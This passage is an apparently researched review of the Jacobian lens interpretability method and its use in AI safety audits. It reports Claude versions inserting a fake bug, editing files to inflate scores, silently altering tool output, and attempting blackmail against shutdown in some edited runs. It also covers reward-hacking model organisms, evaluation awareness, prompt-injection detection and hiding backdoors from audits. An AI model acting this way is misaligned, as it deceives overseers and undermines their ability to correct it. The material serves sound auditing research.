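Here $a(v)$ is the typical size of the effect at a later position. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions within one context, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction of that average that remains after averaging over contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. For example, if a direction has an effect of 2 at every later position but the sign reverses in a quarter of contexts, then $a = 2$, $\rho_\tau = 1$ and $\rho_c = 0.5$. The product is 1, so this direction would rank below one with a steady effect of 1.2.

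The equation follows from the definitions, so experiments can't refute it. They can test whether real models have directions that score well on all three factors, and whether the theory predicts which ones the lens finds. In four open models, the leading J-lens directions had larger effects than random ones. But the directions along which activations vary most also had large effects, and in Qwen3-14B their effects matched those of the J-lens directions after the first five.

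A stricter test used artificial text with known causes. Three hidden states each moved around a ring of positions, and some tokens revealed where they were. The researchers could vary one factor at a time: how long each state persisted, how fast it moved, or whether an earlier token reversed the meaning of what came next. They derived how the lens should rank the states, then trained a small transformer on the text. The lens ranked them as predicted in every training run when persistence varied, and in all but one run at one layer when speed varied.

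In the third variation, one state had its meaning reversed half the time, so its effects should have cancelled completely, giving $\rho_c = 0$. But $\rho_c$ was much higher in the transformer. The researchers suggest that transformers tend to convert information into a form that doesn't depend on context. If large models do this too, averaging would hide less than we would expect from the "negated statement" example.

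The researchers propose extending the lens to a family of lenses that multiply the effect $\tau$ tokens later by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. With $\omega = 0$, this is the usual average over later positions. With $\omega = \pi$, the weights alternate between $-1$ and $1$, so an effect that reverses sign at every token adds up instead of cancelling. Such a lens might reveal fast-changing information like grammar, but so far the researchers have tried it only on the artificial task.

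The tests on open models used one layer per model and one source of text for fitting. They averaged only over later tokens, whereas Anthropic's lens includes the current token. The theory ranks the directions the matrix amplifies most, but the J-lens vector for a word is a mixture of these directions, so the theory doesn't directly predict which words will appear.

### One activation, several descriptions

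Even with a limit on the number of vectors, the breakdown of an activation into J-lens vectors has no unique answer. Suppose four words have these vectors in two dimensions:

$$\text{sea} = (1, 0), \quad \text{animal} = (0, 1), \quad \text{whale} = (0.8,\ 0.6), \quad \text{shark} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

The activation $(1.4,\ 1.4)$ is exactly 1.4 "sea" plus 1.4 "animal", but also one "whale" plus one "shark". Gradient pursuit might return neither of these decompositions. "Whale" and "shark" match the activation equally well, so suppose it picks "whale" first. "Animal" then best matches the remainder, and the final answer is 1.75 "whale" plus 0.35 "animal", which also equals the activation exactly.

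A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because any two non-parallel directions can describe every point in a plane. With 25 vectors in thousands of dimensions, exact ties should be rare. But breakdowns of real activations leave most of the activation unexplained, so quite different sets of words could fit almost equally well. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of 25 is somewhat arbitrary.

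This affects results that depend on the J-space component, such as the comparisons with the remainder. The ranked list of tokens doesn't use the breakdown, and swapping two named words requires solving only for their two strengths, which are unique unless the words' vectors are parallel.

### Why at most a tenth of the variance?

The J-lens vectors that are typically active explain at most 10% more of the variance in activations than the same number of random directions do.

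Variance measures how much activations differ along a direction, not how much the direction affects the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* uses a model with two directions to prove that the two quantities can be unrelated. A change along the first direction always has the same effect. A change along the second has an equally large effect, but its sign alternates from token to token and differs between contexts, so the effects cancel and the average Jacobian keeps only the first direction. If activations have a variance of 0.1 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the lens covers $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%, of the variance. Swapping the variances raises this to about 91% without changing the Jacobians.

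A small share is therefore no evidence that the lens has found something unimportant. In the swaps, which are better evidence, the J-space part of a concept changed answers more often than the much larger remainder did. But the same proof shows that the rest of the activation can matter just as much, because in any single context the second direction affects the output as strongly as the first. Claude, for example, probably uses information outside the J-space when it continues Spanish text or places line breaks.

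A few very large coordinates could also lower the percentage. If one coordinate held 90% of the variance but had little effect, a lens that missed that coordinate and explained half of the remaining variance would explain only 5% of the total.

### The silent first third

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens shows little that people can interpret before about layer 38 of 100. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing to read or the lens fails there.

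The model can put early-layer information into words in the sense that, if a prompt contains "France" and asks Claude to repeat it, the answer depends on the first-layer activation at that word. It is an open question whether early layers also have directions that consistently make particular words more likely across contexts, before later layers have processed them.

The best evidence that something changes in the model itself is the earlier experiment with blended words, which used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences. Its first measurement doesn't involve the lens. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the unmixed countries at some layer, the position of a blended activation $h$ between them is

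$$\frac{\langle h - h_B,\ h_A - h_B\rangle}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

which is 0 for country B and 1 for country A. From about layer 38, this value jumped from one country to the other instead of following the mixture smoothly.

More detailed measurements show a less sharp boundary. The range of mixtures over which the value rose from 0.1 to 0.9 narrowed steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the change was well under way before layer 38. The change happened somewhat earlier along J-lens directions than in the rest of the activation. Halfway through the network, for the most ambiguous mixtures, the J-space part of the activation was close to one country or the other on most trials, while the rest was often still between them.

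The lens ranked the country highly after the first few layers when the input was unmixed, but not until about layer 38 when the input was ambiguous. So the experiment shows that the model settles on one interpretation at roughly the depth where the readouts become informative, but it doesn't show that earlier layers have nothing to read. It also provides little evidence about intermediates, because the countries were in the input and the model didn't have to infer them.

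The result suggests a reason the lens might fail in early layers. A step that selects one of two countries works much like the switch described above. Ordinary text names one country clearly, so a small change before that step would hardly affect the outcome, and the derivative would understate how much the country matters.

The R-lens provides more direct evidence of a fault in the J-lens. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda found that it produces far fewer incoherent tokens at earlier layers than the J-lens does. Since both lenses read the same activations, the difference must come from how they handle derivatives. Coherent tokens can still be wrong, so the important test is whether known intermediates appear at earlier layers. For now, it seems likely that early layers hold less content that is ready to be put into words than later layers do, and that the J-lens misses some of what they hold.

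### Unreadable lists, small models and false alarms

Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often readouts in the workspace layers make no sense, or how many of the unreadable ones are noise from averaging. Fitting two lenses on separate samples of text would help identify the noise, because it should differ between the lenses, while a real concept should produce similar tokens in both. An SAE's reconstruction error indicates how much of an activation it left out, but a ranked list of tokens comes with no comparable measure.

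Results on small models are mixed. Some, described earlier, are weak or partial, and *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a model where even the logit lens works fairly well. GPT-2 may rarely form the intermediates the lens is meant to find, or it may represent them in a way that averaging removes. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and say they don't know how the J-space changes with model size.

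Nobody has measured how often the J-lens shows a concept that the model isn't representing. A general measurement would require a complete list of what an activation contains, and no such list exists. Researchers can measure errors for particular words or tasks. For example, when Claude copied a sentence with no instruction to think about anything else, the chosen target concept almost never ranked first at any layer or position. But results from one task may not carry over to another, or even to a different list of words for the same task. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's word list for detecting test awareness had a median AUC of 0.531, barely above chance, while a longer list reached 0.717.

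False alarms are more likely when someone browses readouts without a word in mind. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in any given top ten. A reader who would accept any of 50 words as a sign of deception, and who looks at 25 layers and 100 positions, should expect about 12 matches by chance. These matches would probably come in clusters, since neighbouring layers and positions have similar readouts. A word that persists over several layers is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent matches.

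## What do the methods add to a safety audit?

A safety audit looks for problems in a model, including ones the model doesn't mention, and transcripts alone can be misleading about these. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* quotes figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests as tests, and the newer Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

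### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a separate model that scores their answers. To test auditing techniques, Marks and colleagues built a model in 2025 with a hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 biases as common to all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted flaw a model organism.

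In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at the start of this model's answers to ordinary requests, such as a multiplication, a recipe for banana bread and "Tell me about yourself". The J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens in the workspace layers for all three kinds of request, most often when one of the biases was relevant, as with the recipe. It showed neither word on any prompt in a version trained without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the flawed model.

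The clean version is an important control because it shows that the J-lens doesn't rank "bias" high everywhere. But the researchers knew which two words to count. The other words were mostly ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have had to notice those two among 25. Nanda is very impressed by the result, since the objective took many researchers a while to find. He also warns that narrow training can make a model activate concepts from its training topic all the time, which may not happen with an objective that arises by accident.

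The usefulness of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for auditing this model depends on the text the SAE was trained on. Bricken and colleagues gave SAEs to automated auditing agents, which are language models that investigate another model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents could succeed when the SAE's training data included the invented documents, and failed when it didn't. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on generic text instead. It gave the agents features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias, and did not reliably help them find the root cause. The J-lens has an advantage here because "reward" and "bias" are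 already in the vocabulary, whereas an SAE has to learn a feature from examples.

The same study gave other agents a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in prose, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation accurate, so the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

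Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to training data. The layer mattered, because the NLA's output mentioned reward-model bias for a layer just before the middle of the model, but only specific habits for a layer two-thirds of the way through. The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights may already have contained information about the invented documents.

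Plain text search also worked well. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. In an audit like this, the J-lens could be useful just for suggesting what to search for.

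### A prompt injection that the model ignored

In another audit, an agent invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and Claude chose recent interpretability research. The agent returned fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Claude ignored these results and made up a report of progress in interpretability instead.

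Claude seems to have taken the results for a prompt injection, an instruction or claim planted in outside material to manipulate a model. Inside the fabricated text, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether Claude had seen the results, the readout changed to words such as "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure". From the transcript alone, Claude's behavior looks like a strange failure to read the results.

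Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript, so the case is a good example of the J-lens suggesting a hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues also say that Claude left the results out because it recognised the injection. That is plausible, but the readout shows only the recognition. To test whether it caused the omission, they would have to remove the directions for those words and see whether Claude then mentioned the results.

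### Signs of deception, and a false alarm

Gurnee and colleagues also read transcripts from the audit that preceded the release of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, then "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another transcript, the model edited a file to raise a performance score, and the readout included "manipulation" and "realistic".

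An auditor who read these transcripts carefully would have caught both actions even without the readouts, which add evidence about how the model represented its own behaviour. A model that represents a bug as fake while adding it is unlikely to have added it by mistake.

A third case shows that such words can mislead. A tool returned a wrong value, and the model silently replaced it with the right one. The J-lens showed "hiding" at the start of the tool call, before the wrong value had come back, so a monitor that searched for that word would have raised an alarm before the model had replaced anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

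Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated what seems to be the same kind of case. They asked Opus 4.6 to use a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an answer. A feature for "ends in 91", active while the model was still reading the question, outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the calculator. Searching for words like "secret" and "hiding" would not have been enough to reach this more innocent explanation.

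Gurnee and colleagues ran a more systematic test on MacDiarmid and colleagues' model organism, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks by exploiting the grading. They compared four stages of its training on 40 ordinary coding requests. When they forced the answer to begin with "I", words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common in the readout at the three later stages and almost absent at the clean first stage.

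These words had already appeared at the second stage, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. They became more common after it learned to cheat, and less common after safety training, which removed only part of its bad behaviour. So the readout tracks something related to the flaw, but it can't distinguish knowing about cheating from being inclined to cheat. Nanda is less impressed by this result because he suspects that a model that misbehaves so broadly has a prominent internal direction for it that many methods could find.

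### Removing the suspicion of a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 read staged emails in which an executive who is having an affair plans to shut down the AI assistant that day. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as Claude read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read the shutdown announcement. But the J-lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and Claude never attempted blackmail.

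To find out whether it behaved well because it suspected a test, Gurnee and colleagues made a list of words that clearly indicated this suspicion, including "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and "mock". They removed the words' J-lens directions at every token in the workspace layers and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

| | Unedited | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
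| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Claude typically began its reasoning by calling the scenario a test of its ethics, but with the edit it treated the shutdown as real. It still refused to blackmail anyone in the large majority of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever the circumstances. Suspecting a test was therefore only one reason for its good behaviour.

Nanda objects that part of the edit's effect may be just to stop Claude from saying those words. A model's reasoning influences what it does next, so a Claude that can't write "this is a test" may act as though it weren't being tested, even if it still recognises the test internally. He thinks banning the words from the output, without changing the activations, might also make such statements much rarer.

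The unedited runs provide some evidence against this explanation. In 29% of them, or about 52 runs, Claude didn't say that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in those runs. If not saying so were enough to produce the edited model's 7% blackmail rate, we would expect about four attempts. Nanda also expects some real effect for this reason. But the evidence is only moderate, because these runs may come mostly from versions of the scenario in which blackmail is less tempting.

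In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams ran a related experiment on models trained to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. It still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and the gap in a smaller model was 65.3 points. So removing the words doesn't always remove the behaviour. But those models had been trained to behave differently in tests, and Claude's choice may depend more on what it writes. Running the blackmail scenario with the words banned from the output would settle the question more directly.

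### Giving the readouts to an automated auditor

People can't read the J-lens output at every layer and token of a long transcript, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an auditing agent could use the lens. The agent, a copy of Opus 4.6, received six Opus 4.6 transcripts and eighteen claims about what the model had been thinking. It could request a readout at any token. Another language model scored each verdict from 0 to 10, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

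The agent with the J-lens did modestly better than an agent with an SAE on four claims and worse on one. Against an agent with an NLA, it did about as well or slightly better on four transcripts and clearly worse on two:

| What the model did | Claims | J-lens against NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to use blackmail, without mentioning a test | 1 | Similar |
| Rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit" | 4 | Similar |
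| Reported 491 when a rigged calculator returned 492 | 4 | Similar |
| Worked out 24 repeatedly, but answered 48 | 3 | Similar |
| Answered an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| Gave 42 as an odd number, after the prompt said that even numbers earned a reward | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

The reference answers came from the NLA study, so an agent with an NLA had a large advantage. If the J-lens had found something true that the NLA missed, the agent would have received no credit for it. The J-lens agent also saw only one layer, to match the NLA, although it was instructed to trust ideas that recur across layers. Given these handicaps, it is encouraging that the J-lens, which needs much less compute, came so close to the NLA on four transcripts.

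One claim about the even-number transcript concerned whether the model knew its answer served a hidden goal and suspected a test. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent reasonably called weak evidence. A list of words can suggest a reward is involved, but it can't easily express that the model is weighing the reward against the user's request.

In the Russian case, the J-lens probably missed a real representation. The user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka", while the J-lens showed nothing Russian at those positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They later found faulty training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. This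 explains why the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint cues.

NLAs are an imperfect standard for judging other methods because their output often includes false claims about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an NLA's output named a particular source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

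An accurate description may also reveal nothing about the model's thinking, because it may only restate the input, as *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) warns. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested whether NLAs for open models could show the steps of a maths problem that the model solved without writing them out, and concluded "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

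### How accurate is the J-lens as a detector?

A detector has to give a yes or no, or a score, without a person picking out the interesting words. To measure suspicion of being tested, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log-probability that the J-lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with NLA verdicts at the starts of Opus 4.6's turns in audit transcripts. The NLA had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, and the J-lens score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853.

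This is good agreement, but it would still produce many false alarms. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.853, a threshold that wrongly flags 15% of ordinary positions would catch about 67% of the 198. Over all 94,000 positions, that is about 133 correct flags and 14,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The J-lens could narrow the search, but someone or something would have to check each flag.

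The NLA is also an imperfect reference. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly stated it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per transcript. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test even right next to such a statement. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests.

Other checks support using the J-lens score for comparisons. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea of a test moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of tests. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered the score on all eleven sets, with a statistically clear drop on eight. But only 12 of 16 sets of tests scored above real coding sessions, and only 10 above real conversations, so a single cut-off for "suspects a test" would misclassify a lot of text.

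*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a stricter reference than an NLA. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. Of 22 J-lens scores, the best compared a long list of words about testing with a list about real use:

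| Prompts | "Fictional" and "simulation" | Longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |

The longer lists beat the best linear probe, whose median AUC was 0.661. But the researchers picked them as the best of 22 on these same prompts, which inflates their score. On the reasoning problems, the prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, much better than either the lists or the probe.

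The symbol mostly tracked the format of exam questions and hardly appeared on staged ethical scenarios. "Fictional" and "simulation" fit those scenarios much better than they fit a multiple-choice exam, which may partly explain their poor result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* concludes that none of the methods it tested is reliable, even in this fairly easy setting.

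A commenter on Nanda's review preregistered another comparison with plain text, using a ready-made lens for Qwen2.5-7B and a model that sometimes followed hints without saying so. On new data, the J-lens scored 0.746, while a baseline that only counted words in the transcript, giving rare words more weight, scored 0.690. The lead was smaller than the margin set beforehand, so the test didn't establish that looking inside the model was better than reading its text.

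On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the J-lens scored 0.591. The commenter describes this as chance and concludes that the lens did not indicate concealment where there was none. That reading is somewhat generous, because the reported interval, 0.532 to 0.659, is entirely above the chance level of 0.5.

### Attacks that the model doesn't recognise

A detector that reads what a model recognises may fail when the model is fooled. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared ways of detecting prompt injections in two open models. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts, and scored failed and successful attacks separately. The table shows AUCs for three of their five methods:

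| Method | Qwen, failed attacks | Qwen, successful | Gemma, failed attacks | Gemma, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on J-lens readouts | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.636 | 0.887 |

The J-lens was worse at detecting the successful attacks, which matter most. In Gemma, it was barely better than guessing, even though, unlike most of the other methods, it could use activations from the response. This is probably because a model that recognises an injection often ignores it, as Opus 4.5 did. Attention Tracker measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction, so its signal is clearest when the model is starting to follow the injected text.

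Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee a safe response. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, which examined 634 turns where a probe had detected an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) checks whether a model recognises danger by reading the J-lens once, after the model has processed a prompt and before it writes anything. This is an efficient way to compare models because it avoids generating several hundred tokens and having a second model grade them. However, a model may recognise a danger and comply anyway, so the check does not show whether the model will refuse.

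### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour, but can often compare the suspect model with the public model it was made from. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* made this comparison for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model bring up whales whenever the prompt contained "«DEPLOY-7»".

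The researchers subtracted the original model's weights from the suspect model's, found the directions that the extra training had taught each layer to write most strongly, and used a lens to turn those directions into words. For the whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale word came 28th overall with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++-lens, the variant that weights clusters of activations. Within single layers, the J-lens usually did better than the logit lens, but it also ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers, which pushed "whale" down the combined list. The J++-lens put a telling word in the top ten in eleven of twelve settings.

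These ranks overstate what an auditor would find, because the researchers knew which words to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words were as prominent in one control as in the backdoored model. Without that control, those words would have looked like a successful detection of the backdoor.

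An attacker can also hide the evidence. When the researchers trained some backdoored models to give the telltale words very low probability on ordinary prompts, methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text mostly failed. With the logit lens, for example, the highest-ranked whale word in the activation comparison fell from 131st to 13,983rd. The weight comparison still worked, but an attacker can defeat it by rearranging the network's hidden units, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. None of the methods withstood both the extra training and the rearrangement.

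### What does a clean readout rule out?

The J-lens seems more useful for forming a hypothesis than for confirming one, which is also Nanda's view. The strongest confirmations in these audits came from other evidence. In the Russian case, the researchers changed a word in the prompt and found the faulty training data. For the model that pleased its graders, the invented documents would confirm the suspicion raised by "reward" and "bias". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise recommend starting with a quick reading when using NLAs, then running more demanding checks.

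A readout that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that shows something. For example, the readouts of the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks contained no sign of deception on prompts that weren't about coding, so an auditor who had only chatted with it would have found nothing at any stage of its training. A readout could also miss a harmful habit that is automatic enough to bypass the J-space, or a plan that has no one-word name. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly.

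How reassuring a clean readout should be depends on how often the method detects a problem that is there. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the J-lens raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. If it detects 70% of real hidden objectives, a clean readout lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 3.6\%$$

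If it detects 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 9%. We don't know which figure is closer to the truth. Researchers can measure detection rates on model organisms, but these have deliberately implanted flaws, often created through narrow training that may make the flaws unusually easy to find.
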